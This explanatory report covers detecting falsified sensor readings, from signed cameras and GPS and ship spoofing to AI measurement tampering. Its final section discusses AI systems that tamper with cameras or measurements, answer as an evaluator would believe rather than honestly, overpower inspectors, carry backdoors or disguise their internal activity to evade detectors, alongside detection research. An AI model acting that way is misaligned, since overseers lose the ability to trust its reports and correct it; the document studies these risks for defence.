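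Even a perfect barrier protects only what happens behind the lens. If somebody places a screen in front of the camera and plays a recording on it, the camera films the screen, adds the correct time and produces a valid signature. The signature shows that this camera captured this light at this moment, but not whether the light came from the room or from a screen.

That question matters most when the people being watched control the room. Valente and Cárdenas mention cameras that monitor uranium enrichment plants to verify that countries comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspected country runs the building, and the inspectors are away most of the time, so this is another case of a cooperative victim. The inspectors, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, use cameras that sign their images and sit in sealed housings designed to show whether anyone has opened them.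 The seals protect the camera and its keys, but inspectors still need other evidence about what stood in front of the lens.

### A proposal to compare a fleet of cameras

An organization with many cameras could compare them with one another. *MVPS Video-Surveillance and CCTV Profile* (Melegassi, 2026), an internet draft from May, proposes a way to do so. Anyone can submit such a draft. This one was an individual proposal that no standards body had endorsed, and it was due to expire on 30 November 2026.

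The draft adds up the ordinary delays between capture and arrival, which come from clock errors, video compression, buffering and the gap between frames. For a good business camera they total about 64 milliseconds. If the system compares its cameras once a second, a replayed feed stands out when it is at least 936 milliseconds old:

1,000 − 64 = 936

For a cheaper camera with delays of 467 milliseconds, the minimum is 533 milliseconds. Any loop recorded earlier in the day would be far older than either.

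This guarantee requires each camera to sign its capture times. But a receiver with an accurate clock could then detect the delay in a single feed, so the other cameras add little. They would help more if an attacker could falsify the times, because cameras with overlapping views might then show inconsistent shadows, lighting or movement. Melegassi presents this as an untested conjecture and warns users not to rely on it. The draft's seven successful checks come from a program that evaluates its formulas and uses no footage from real cameras.

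### How the checks compare

The first three columns of results below follow from how each check works, and the last describes what researchers tested.

| Check | Old loop inserted on the network | Malware in the camera that follows the scene | Screen in front of the lens | Tests with an attacker who knew the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for repeated frames | Detects it if the copies are close enough | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it | A demonstration designed around its limits, without detection rates |
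| Comparison with Wi-Fi | Detects it if people move differently | Same | Same | None |
| Random string on a display | Detects it | Misses it if the malware copies the string well | Detects it if the screen hides the display | Alarm-rule attack tested; copied string shown in one example |
| Mains-frequency trace | Detects it if the recording has a usable trace | Misses it if the malware adds a current trace | May miss it, because the room adds a current trace | None |
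| Signed video with capture time | Detects it | Misses it if the malware acts before signing | Misses it | None |
| Trusted hardware | Needs signed video as well | Prevents it if the barrier holds | Misses it | Designed against the team's own malware |

Only the random string meets the standard used for the other sensors: it held up in a test against an attacker who knew the method, but only when that attacker couldn't paste the current string into the picture. The Wi-Fi comparison has the most impressive detection rate, but the attackers in its test didn't try to match their recordings to what was happening in the room.

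## Why laboratory detection rates and performance in service differ

Anyone considering a check like the Wi-Fi comparison would want to know how far its 98.8% detection rate falls when attackers know about it, and how often the guard would have to respond to false alarms. Most disputes about detection methods concern one of these two questions.

Image recognition researchers have long tested defenses against informed attackers. The best evidence on alarms comes from aircraft and ships, which now encounter counterfeit satellite signals in ordinary service.

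### Attacks designed after the detector

Image-recognition software can misclassify adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that they still look natural. Several groups proposed detectors that assumed these images differ inherently from natural ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Many missed altered images even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten by designing an attack for each. The differences the detectors relied on weren't inherent, so an attacker could avoid producing them.

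*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines a way to test defenses that also works for sensors. The defender first specifies the defense completely. The attacker then designs an attack using everything known about the defense, within agreed limits on what an attacker can know and do. If the defender changes anything afterwards, the earlier result no longer counts and the attacker gets another turn.

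The paper also recommends scoring a defense by the best attack on each image. Suppose that in a test of ten images, one attack works on the first five and another works on the last five. Each attack succeeds half the time, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image succeeds every time. This score can be too pessimistic for sensors, because someone attacking a plant may get only one try before an alarm sounds, unless the attacker can rehearse on a copy of the detector.

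By 2020, researchers who proposed image defenses often tried adaptive attacks on their own work before publishing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses that had been tested this way and got around all of them. No single strategy would have worked against every defense, and the team concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. An inventor's failure to defeat their own detector is therefore weak evidence that others will fail too. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the image defenses that do withstand adaptive attacks have serious drawbacks, such as lower accuracy on ordinary images or guarantees that cover only tiny changes.

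This history doesn't show that sensor checks will fail in the same way. Someone attacking an image classifier can usually change every pixel, while someone spoofing a ship from one transmitter can't make the signals arrive from several directions. The sensor methods that have held up best depend on such a limit on the attacker or on a secret, and a detector that has only learned what past attacks looked like has neither.

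### What recent tests found

In the hydraulic rig study by Chebolu and colleagues, the detection rate depended heavily on the type of attack. Their detector raised a false alarm in 3.18% of the rig's operating cycles. When the team made random changes to one or two sensor channels, it raised an alarm in a median of 95.9% of cases. When they chose changes that would make a worn part look healthy while disturbing the detector as little as possible, the figure was 49.2%. Tests using only random changes would therefore have greatly overstated how often the detector would catch these chosen attacks.

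Chebolu and colleagues repeated the attacks using substitute models instead of an exact copy of the system, some trained on as little as a tenth of the data. Depending on the substitute, the attacks kept between about a third and all of their typical effect on the diagnosis. Keeping a detector's settings secret may therefore give little protection if an attacker can collect similar data.

In *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) tried to prepare a detector for new attacks by training it against an attacker that keeps changing. A program searches for manipulations that push a system into an unsafe state, and the detector learns from the data it misclassified. They injected 336 attacks into a simulated chemical plant and 300 into a real robotic assembly station. On separate test sets, the detector caught about 86% of the attacks on each system (89 of 103 on the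 plant and 38 of 44 on the robot). On the plant, its false-alarm rate was a third of the best competing method's.

Training against varied attacks seems to help, but testing on a fixed set of attacks doesn't count as an adaptive attack. Under the 2018 definition, someone would still have to study the finished detector and design new attacks for it. Tramèr and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that an automated search can replace that person.

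Wang and colleagues' recent tests of Galileo receivers and Park and Yoo's recent drone simulations did include informed attackers, who were more successful in both.

### Problems with benchmark datasets

Many published detection rates come from a few shared recordings of industrial sensors. Hu and colleagues criticize the datasets available for training these detectors because most contain only normal operation. Recording real attacks takes time and expertise, and the choice of attacks can bias the result. Automated tools produce more attacks, but many are redundant or noisy. Gaps in the data can hide serious weaknesses, as Erba and Tippenhauer had already shown with flat readings.

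Attacks are also far more common in these datasets than in a working plant. The WADI water dataset has 15 attacks in two days. Suppose a detector catches 12 of them and raises six false alarms, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. In a plant with one attack a year, the same detector would raise at most one real alarm and about 1,100 false ones a year.

The scoring method can matter just as much. If one of ten attacks lasts ten hours and the others last ten minutes each, a detector that flags all of the long attack and misses the rest covers 87% of the time under attack but detects only 10% of the attacks. Erba and colleagues' recall figures count time steps, while Hu and colleagues' 89 of 103 counts attacks, so readers can't compare them directly.

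### Spoofing and jamming in aviation

Many news reports count jamming and spoofing together, although they call for different defenses. A jammed receiver usually stops giving a position, and the crew can see that it has failed, while a spoofed receiver keeps giving a position that may be false.

*GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) separates them. Faqir works for IATA, the airlines' association, and presented its data for January 2023 to September 2024 at a regional aviation safety meeting in Doha.

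| Event | Source | Number | Per 1,000 flights | Increase in number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Incident reports | 25,756 | 0.54 | 58% |
| Spoofing | Incident reports | 10,497 | 0.21 | 375% |
| Terrain warning | Incident reports | 8,896 | 0.19 | 384% |
| Terrain warning while cruising | Flight data | 15,023 | 1.20 | 231% |
| Loss of GPS signal | Flight data | 998,073 | 79.85 | 21% |

The terrain warnings come from a system that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and tells the crew to climb if the ground is too close. An airliner at cruising altitude is normally far above any terrain, so nearly all of the 15,023 warnings at that altitude must have been false. Their locations suggest that spoofing caused many of them. Egypt had the most terrain warnings, and Cairo's airspace had the most reported spoofing, while jamming reports were most common around Ankara and Baghdad.

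Faqir says interference also causes failures in air traffic systems that get their time from satellites, but doesn't count those failures.

The spoofing reports average about 500 a month, which probably far understates the number of incidents. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a workgroup's estimate that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing between 15 July and 15 August 2024, some 80 times as many. Slides from a September 2026 workshop, published by ICAO (2026), the United Nations' civil aviation agency, help explain the gap by comparing pilots' reports with events detected by monitoring between December 2025 and May 2026. Monitoring detected 2,152 cases of spoofing and 11,251 of jamming, while pilots filed 798 reports. The monthly number of reports ranged from 2.6% to 8.1% of the number of detected events.

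Two other widely quoted figures cover all interference, most of which may have been jamming rather than spoofing. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025) cites a report to ICAO by six European countries that found almost 123,000 affected flights. Travel Tomorrow reports that interference affected 27.4% of flights in the Baltic region in one April.

Interference can also move an aircraft from its assigned path. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), by CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, describes an aircraft that departed from its assigned altitude and puts the number of interference events at thousands per day. IATA's risk assessment, *Global Navigation Satellite System Radio Frequency Interference*, links interference to the risk of flight into terrain, mid-air collisions and runway accidents.

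### A study of 367,000 ships

Large ships continuously broadcast their position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The position comes from the ship's own satellite receiver, so a ship whose receiver is spoofed broadcasts a false position. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) at the Georgia Institute of Technology used these broadcasts to look for spoofing worldwide. They analyzed more than 367,000 vessels over a little more than two months, starting in late November 2024.

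The method has two stages:

1. A Kalman filter predicts each ship's next position, assuming a steady speed and heading. The software flags a position if it is more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or is on land. An episode begins when at least 70% of the positions in a 30-minute window look wrong.
2. The software then looks for places where many ships had such episodes at overlapping times. A faulty transponder affects one ship, while a powerful false signal affects every ship in range.

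The first stage flagged 2,663 ships, or about 0.7%. The second stage found 31 zones, and Raymaker and colleagues consider the evidence of spoofing strong in 22. Outside reports or known conflicts support that finding in 13 of the 22, including zones in the Black Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. The only evidence for the other nine is the pattern of movement.

False alarms seem rare. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing, the method flagged a median of less than 0.1% of ships and never more than 1%. But the detection rate is unknown because no one had independent measurements from on board the ships. The number of ships counted as affected also depends heavily on the criteria. When many ships in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump at the same time on 31 December, the count was 13 under the strict definition and 1,196 under the loose one. Public American data showed the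 same pattern, so a fault in the commercial data is unlikely to be the cause.

Several ships' reported positions can jump at the same time without a hostile attack. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe a night in January 2026 when this happened to at least seven ships near Los Angeles and Long Beach. One container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, and another vessel's AIS signal disappeared for almost an hour. The local harbor safety committee named a GPS test as the likely cause in its minutes. All the ships reached port safely.

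That event also makes it harder to tell spoofing from jamming. Raymaker and colleagues rule out jamming because it normally causes gaps rather than coherent false tracks. Off California, both gaps and jumps appeared within an hour. Haley and Goward consider the jumps consistent with spoofing, but one track, as described, could also have come from other kinds of disruption. A long, straight false track shared by many ships is better evidence of spoofing than a few scattered jumps.

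### The grounding of the *MSC Antonia*

On 10 May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah on its way from Sudan and stayed there for more than five weeks. The public explanations of the cause come from ship-tracking companies, not an official accident investigation. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that two of these companies, Windward and Pole Star Global, found signs of spoofing, but that the ship's operator had not confirmed it. The shipping association BIMCO still writes that a ship "allegedly" ran aground in the Red Sea after spoofing.

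There is good evidence of GPS interference in the area. According to gCaptain, Britain's maritime security service received several reports of GPS disruption lasting hours in the Red Sea the day before the grounding. Raymaker and colleagues also found that ships near Port Sudan had shown false straight-line tracks in January. The latitude of these tracks matched that of the *Antonia*'s false track to five decimal places of a degree, or about a metre. This strongly suggests that the same source affected all the ships, but not that it caused the grounding.

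Some accounts confuse jamming with spoofing. In Ship Management International's *Pole Star Global comments on MSC vessel grounding after reported GPS jamming*, a Pole Star captain blames jamming but then describes fake signals, which would be spoofing.

Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that AIS data at one point placed the ship some 80 kilometres inland. A crew that saw this position would have known it was wrong. The crew may have followed a more plausible false track at another time, or they may have distrusted GPS and misjudged where they really were. The public accounts don't establish which happened. An alarm would have helped in the first case, but in the second the crew would have needed another reliable source of position.

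It is risky to infer a cause from interference alone, as a collision the following month shows. The tanker *Front Eagle* had shown false AIS positions several times before it hit another tanker off the United Arab Emirates, but the law firm HFW says spoofing played no part in the collision.

### Why crude spoofing succeeds

The spoofing in these records is mostly crude, partly because subtle spoofing would rarely be recorded. The drift that fooled the yacht's crew was half a metre per second. AIS reports are usually at most three minutes apart, and in that time the drift adds up to 90 metres, far below Raymaker and colleagues' 5-kilometre threshold. Their filter also corrects its estimate with every report, so it would treat the drift as ordinary movement. They acknowledge that the method misses small displacements and short episodes, and call their results a lower bound.

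Some attackers also have no reason to be subtle. Near Israel, dozens of ships appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan. Raymaker and colleagues think this was probably a side effect of air defense against drones and missiles, so whoever sent the signals may not have cared whether a ship's crew noticed.

For this kind of spoofing, laboratory tests with an adaptive attacker can make a detector look worse than it would be in service. Speeds above 60 knots accounted for 45% of the episodes in the ship study, and a receiver could flag such a speed using only its own recent positions and a clock. An informed attacker could easily avoid this check, but many operators of the transmitters now affecting ships apparently don't try to. They might start if more receivers had the check, at least where ships are the intended target.

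Many receivers in service don't have spoofing detection. Inside GNSS notes that most commercial vessels rely heavily on satellite navigation, often without checking it against radar or visual bearings, and that shipboard systems may have no alert for spoofing.

Even when an alarm works, people may dismiss it. A 2022 near miss on the Great Barrier Reef provides official evidence of this, although it involved a fault, not an attack. *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024), from ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, reports that one of three GPS units on the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* began giving false positions, probably because of a bad antenna. The ship's displays used those positions, and neither the pilot nor the crew realized they were false. The ship came within 200 metres of grounding.

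A traffic monitoring center ashore received a grounding alert. ATSB's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* reports that the operator thought the unusual display was an error, so nobody warned the ship in time. The operator was right that something was wrong with the data, but the ship was also in danger. The ship had two spare GPS units, but they didn't help because nobody compared them.

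False terrain warnings could create a similar problem in aircraft. Crews who learn that warnings over certain countries are usually false may respond more slowly to a real one. Switching the function off would stop the false alarms but also remove the protection. Faqir's data don't show how often crews ignored or disabled the warnings, so the size of this risk is unclear.

### After the alarm

A crew that knows its GPS position is false still has to navigate. Most official advice is to use methods that don't depend on satellites. *Safety alert Persian Gulf and GPS spoofing*, which Forbes-Gearey wrote for a ship insurer, tells crews to compare GPS with radar and visual bearings. The European naval information center MSCIO (2025) suggests non-electronic navigation in affected parts of the Red Sea.

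These old methods can work well against a forgery that affects only one system. Slides by the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO describe a fake ship that appeared on a tanker's AIS display and moved like a real one, apparently to force the tanker into Iranian waters. The crew found no radar echo and saw nothing through binoculars. A false AIS message is a different attack from a false satellite signal, but the crew can check for either by looking for an object that should be there.

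Over an ocean at night, pilots can't learn much about their position by looking outside, and they can't stop the aircraft while they work out where they are. Some aircraft's navigation systems also fail to recover after leaving the area of interference. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes ICAO on flights that encounter jamming or spoofing before they reach the North Atlantic and whose navigation systems can't recover in flight, which adds to the workload of pilots and controllers there. ICAO's 2026 workshop slides include an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that first encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. Quick detection is of limited use to these aircraft unless their equipment can also discard the false data and start again.

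Older positioning systems can fill some of the gap. In a regional paper, ICAO asks countries to maintain conventional navigation aids, especially the instrument landing systems that guide aircraft to a runway by ground-based radio. These landing systems cost money to maintain and cover only the last part of a flight. For clocks, TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026) lists local clocks, atomic references and fiber-optic links as backups. A power grid or phone network can run on these for a while after it loses satellite time, but it needs a way to detect that it should switch.

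### What Jammertest can and can't measure

Jammertest lets equipment makers look for such failures before their customers find them. In a 2024 test described by TechSpot, Harald Hauglin of the Norwegian Metrology Service and his team raised the strength of a false signal over about 40 minutes, and a map display gradually showed the test site moving into the Norwegian Sea. The false tracks of a helicopter and a small plane came from other tests that year, although TechSpot's headline suggests that the helicopter was part of this one.

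The team also measured how far the false signal moved a clock that relied on the local satellite signals. They compared it with a clock connected by fiber-optic cable to a receiver outside the test area. The interference couldn't reach that receiver, so the difference between the clocks, in nanoseconds, showed how far the first clock had moved.

At Jammertest in September 2026, receivers successfully used Galileo's new encrypted signals, but that result isn't a detection rate. Jammertest is short, and its organizers don't normally adapt their attacks to each detector, so it shows whether equipment fails under realistic signals better than it shows how often the equipment would raise false alarms over a year.

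### Tests that would settle the dispute

A convincing test would set informed attackers against equipment already in use and report the false-alarm rate with the result. Existing studies usually have only some of these features. Urbina and colleagues had false-alarm data from a working utility but could attack only a testbed. Wang and colleagues attacked commercial receivers but studied wrongly accepted data rather than false alarms.

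People other than a detector's inventors should attack it, and they should start after the design and alarm threshold are fixed. The published result should list what the attackers knew, which sensors or signals they could change, and the largest error they caused before an alarm.

False alarms need a separate and much longer test. If a detector runs for a time *T* without a false alarm, and false alarms occur at random at an average rate *λ*, the chance of that quiet period is

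e^(−*λT*)

The chance that a detector with a false alarm rate of *λ* raises no false alarms during a test of length *T* falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3. After a test with no false alarms, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/*T*. A claim of less than one false alarm a month requires about three months of testing without one. A fleet of 100 ships in similar conditions could collect that much data in a day, but a day of good weather wouldn't include the storms, harbors and ordinary jamming that cause many false alarms.

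Finally, the test should continue after the alarm. The equipment's usual operators should receive it during ordinary work, without knowing when to expect it. Researchers could then measure how many act on it, how long they take, and whether they can find a position or time they can trust.

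## AI systems that tamper with measurements: the problem and the evidence

In the attacks on plants, ships and cameras, a person set out to falsify sensor readings. An AI system could also produce false readings without anyone intending it. If developers select a system for good readings, and false readings are easier to produce than good outcomes, training or planning may favor the false readings. Measurement tampering is when an AI system manipulates measurements so that an outcome looks good when it is not.

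### The diamond in the vault

The best-known description of the problem is a thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organization. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but they can't coordinate the building's many devices well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI system operates them. The system works in three steps:

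1. A prediction model takes the recent video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
2. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments.
3. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best judgment.

People can follow a simple plan, such as closing a door on a thief, but when a plan has too many steps, they can judge it only by the predicted video. One plan might keep the thief out, while another replaces the diamond with a convincing fake or tampers with the camera. If both videos show a diamond on its pedestal, they provide no basis for choosing the first plan. Better predictions don't solve the problem, because the model already predicts both videos correctly.

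Adding cameras helps because a bad plan then has to produce several false views that agree. Christiano and colleagues consider independent sensors a sensible precaution but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that deceives every sensor, and nobody could know in advance how many would be enough. They also think it would be dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. Sending a person to look doesn't fully solve the problem, because in the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

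Defenders could also keep some sensor data out of the planning process and use it as a check. *some hacky elk ideas* suggests that this works best when faking the held-out data requires different work than faking the rest. Sensors in a car or a drone swarm need to be independent in the same way.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* makes a stronger case for hardening sensors. Defenders could install many redundant sensors, hire people to attack them, and use other AI systems to look for weaknesses. They wouldn't have to prove tampering, since they could reject any plan that left suspicious traces. But a sensor reading is a record in a data center, and a system that controlled the data center could change the record no matter how many sensors there were. Safety would also depend on defenders staying ahead of the most capable AI systems.

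### Asking the model what it knows

Christiano and colleagues would prefer to get the missing information from the prediction model. To predict that a hacked camera will still show a diamond, the model's calculations must account for the hacking. They call this information latent knowledge, because the model uses it but the predicted video doesn't reveal it. If people could find out from the model whether the diamond was still in the room, they could reject a bad plan without understanding how it worked.

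The obvious approach is to add a component that answers questions, called a reporter, and train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answers. However, two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A direct translator finds the relevant information in the model's calculations and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

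The two reporters agree whenever people can tell what happened. When a plan deceives people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the training answers contain mistakes, the human simulator copies them and so scores higher than the direct translator.

In one proposed remedy, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then supplies the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observers check only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates these observers would give wrong answers in training, but one that imitates a person thorough enough to check all 100 flaws would pass. That reporter could still be wrong about a plan that exploits something no person would think of.

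Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. Let *Y* be a fact that the people asking can't observe, such as whether the diamond is present. An honest answer is the value *y* that maximizes

*P*(*Y* = *y* | what the AI observes)

according to the AI's own model of the world. An evaluation simulator, their more general version of the human simulator, instead gives the value that maximizes

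*P*(*Y* = *y* | what the evaluator observes)

Suppose the AI sees data showing that a robber has swapped the diamond, and puts the chance that the real one is present at 1%. The evaluator sees only the video and would put the chance at 99%. If asked whether the real diamond is present, an honest AI would say no, but an evaluation simulator would say yes because it answers as the evaluator would.

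Friedl and colleagues prove two results about training that rewards answers the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, honest AIs and evaluation simulators can perform equally well in training, so selecting only for performance can't guarantee honesty.

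The second result does not show how likely an AI is to be dishonest. It also does not rule out methods that examine the AI's internal calculations or favor honest AIs in some other way. The proof assumes that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so it does not address the problem of translating between different concepts.

### An early test on four datasets

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a detector could use a model's internal information to find tampering. They built four sets of text examples in which several measurements could all look good while the real outcome was bad, but they didn't train an AI system to tamper.

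| Dataset | Real outcome | Measurements | How all of them can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A program's list still contains a diamond object | The list's maximum shine, maximum hardness and printed description | Code adds decoys or rewrites the functions that report these properties |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The AI plans to deceive the auditor |
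| Text properties | A text meets a particular condition, which triggers three edits | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and movie references | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | The results of five to ten tests | The tests miss the error |

In one vault example, the program replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and rewrites the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond. In the stories, the language model GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the answer treated as true.

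Each dataset has a small trusted part, where the measurements always match the real outcome, and a larger untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. The detection methods could use the measurements from both parts, but not the real outcomes in the untrusted part. This setup imitates the situation of a developer who understands an AI system's simple actions but not its complicated ones.

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a tampering detector. The simplest methods trained the model on trusted examples alone, or used its confidence that all the measurements would be good. Most of the other methods used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity:

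- Probing for evidence of tampering trains the probe to separate trusted examples from those with contradictory measurements. A failed attempt at tampering may leave such a contradiction, and the probe might then also recognize successful attempts.
- Dirtiness probing separates good results in the trusted data from good results in the untrusted data, in the hope that fake successes look stranger than real ones.
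- Probing after concept erasure removes the information about whether all the measurements are good, then trains the probe on what remains.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model but leaves out the overall result for untrusted examples where every measurement is good. The aim is to keep the model from learning to count tampering as success.

The team scored each method by the probability that it would rate a random real success above a random fake one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

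On the vault dataset, four methods beat the simplest ones. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The paper's results section reports that no method came close to a probe trained on the real outcomes, but its summary table lists four that did.

A detector with a score of 0.93 can still raise many false alarms. Roger and colleagues set a threshold without knowing which successes were fake, by fitting two bell curves to the scores. They aimed to miss 5% of the fakes, and the two best probes missed 3.8% and 3.5%. If the scores of real and fake successes follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that scores 0.93 and misses 3.8% of fakes will reject about 38% of real successes. A developer filtering training data might accept that rate, but a power plant operator probably wouldn't.

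On the stories, all three probing methods described above beat the simplest methods but fell far short of the nearly perfect probe trained on real outcomes. On text properties, dirtiness probing and probing for evidence beat both chance and the simplest methods. No method beat the simplest ones on function correctness. The underlying models predicted the measurements less accurately on text properties and function correctness (scores of 0.75 to 0.84) than on the other two datasets (0.91 to 0.97), so the detectors had less information to use.

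Contradictory measurements are also weaker evidence of tampering in these two datasets than when a thief fools only one of two cameras, because a program with an innocent bug may pass some tests and fail others.

Probing for evidence also has a weakness that a capable AI system could expose. In one version of the stories, the researchers added a note saying whether the auditor would find signs of tampering. The method then failed, probably because the probe had learned to recognize tampering that the auditor would notice, rather than tampering in general. The auditor wouldn't notice successful tampering. Training a whole model to predict evidence of tampering worked much better on this version, with some variants scoring 0.90 to 0.95.

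The examples were fixed, so they did not adapt to the detectors. Roger and colleagues suggest that future tests use AI systems trained to avoid detection.

### Did the good reading arise for the usual reason?

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether a good reading arose for the same reason as good readings in trusted cases. A detector using this approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, might not need to know where the diamond is.

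In a trusted video, the diamond looks the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. If a robber swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation no longer applies. The picture now looks the same only because the robber copied the diamond. If the robber hacks the camera instead, the picture no longer comes from light in the room.

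The proposal states this more generally. Let *f*(*x*) measure how strongly a model predicts that the diamond will appear safe in situation *x*. Across trusted situations, *f* varies around an average, E[*f*], for reasons that the detector has learned. For a new situation *x*\*, the detector asks how much of the difference

*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

those reasons explain. An ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs, but a model may process an unusual input normally, or process an ordinary-looking one in an abnormal way.

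The proposal is attractive because defenders need neither examples of successful tampering nor an understanding of how it works. The same approach might catch an AI system that behaves well in training for one reason and badly in use for another. But it depends on a precise definition of an explanation, which the Alignment Research Center didn't yet have. The center also thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

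Existing detectors use simpler substitutes for explanations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with names from the first group. They then had to recognize when the model was following the faulty rule on hard questions with unfamiliar names from both groups.

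No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Among those that also used unlabeled test questions, the best averaged 0.94 on the model Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's tasks other than arithmetic, every average score was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. An earlier version of the test, which used only the names Alice and Bob, was easier on most tasks. This suggests that detectors had been relying partly on the name rather than on the faulty reasoning. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful when little is at stake, but need to improve before anyone relies on them for serious risks.

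A newer method has much better results on a different problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested it mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone has trained a model to show in response to a particular trigger. A model might label a picture "airplane" because it shows wings, or because a checkerboard patch in it activates a backdoor.

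The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. After each change, it measures the model's error on some trusted examples and on the new input. If the model processes them in the same way, the errors should rise and fall together. If the new input activates a backdoor, its errors should follow a different pattern. In the basic version, the score for an input *x* is the average correlation with the trusted examples *z*ᵢ:

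score(*x*) = averageᵢ corr(error on *z*ᵢ, error on *x*)

A low score suggests an unusual mechanism. Keenan and colleagues explain that a backdoor has to leave normal behavior intact to stay hidden, so it tends to depend on weight changes that barely affect the trusted examples.

The method averaged 0.93 on a benchmark's effectiveness rating across seven attacks and four image datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor. It also worked on models that had learned to disguise their internal activity, a disguise that defeats detectors that read the activity directly. The disguise wasn't aimed at the correlations this method uses, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who targets them.

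Keenan and colleagues use backdoored models as stand-ins for models that have become deceptive on their own, which researchers can't readily obtain. Because each backdoor is added separately from the model's ordinary abilities, it may be easier to detect than tampering that uses the same abilities as honest work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that researchers still need better ways to divide a network into mechanisms before they can be confident about which one is active.

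The Alignment Research Center suggests a stricter backdoor test, in which the defender commits to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. That would give the attacker the same advantage that attackers have in the adaptive tests of image defenses.

### Can every mechanism be told apart?

The main objection to mechanistic anomaly detection is that there may be no practical way to tell which of two different mechanisms produced a result. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, someone picks a smaller number *a* and checks whether *a*ⁿ leaves a remainder of *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for many choices of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice.

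The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. 561 passes the test because of this coincidence, while a prime passes because it has no smaller factors.

Suppose a computer searches for numbers that pass the test and also have a second property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. It may return mostly Carmichael numbers. Similarly, a search for plans that lead to good readings may return mostly plans that tamper with the measurements if real success is harder to achieve.

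Mathematicians used the Fermat test before they found practical tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers. An AI system might likewise learn to predict good readings before anyone, including the system itself, has a practical way to tell which ones came from tampering. Asking the system would then fail too, because training can't teach it to report tampering accurately if no practical calculation can identify it.

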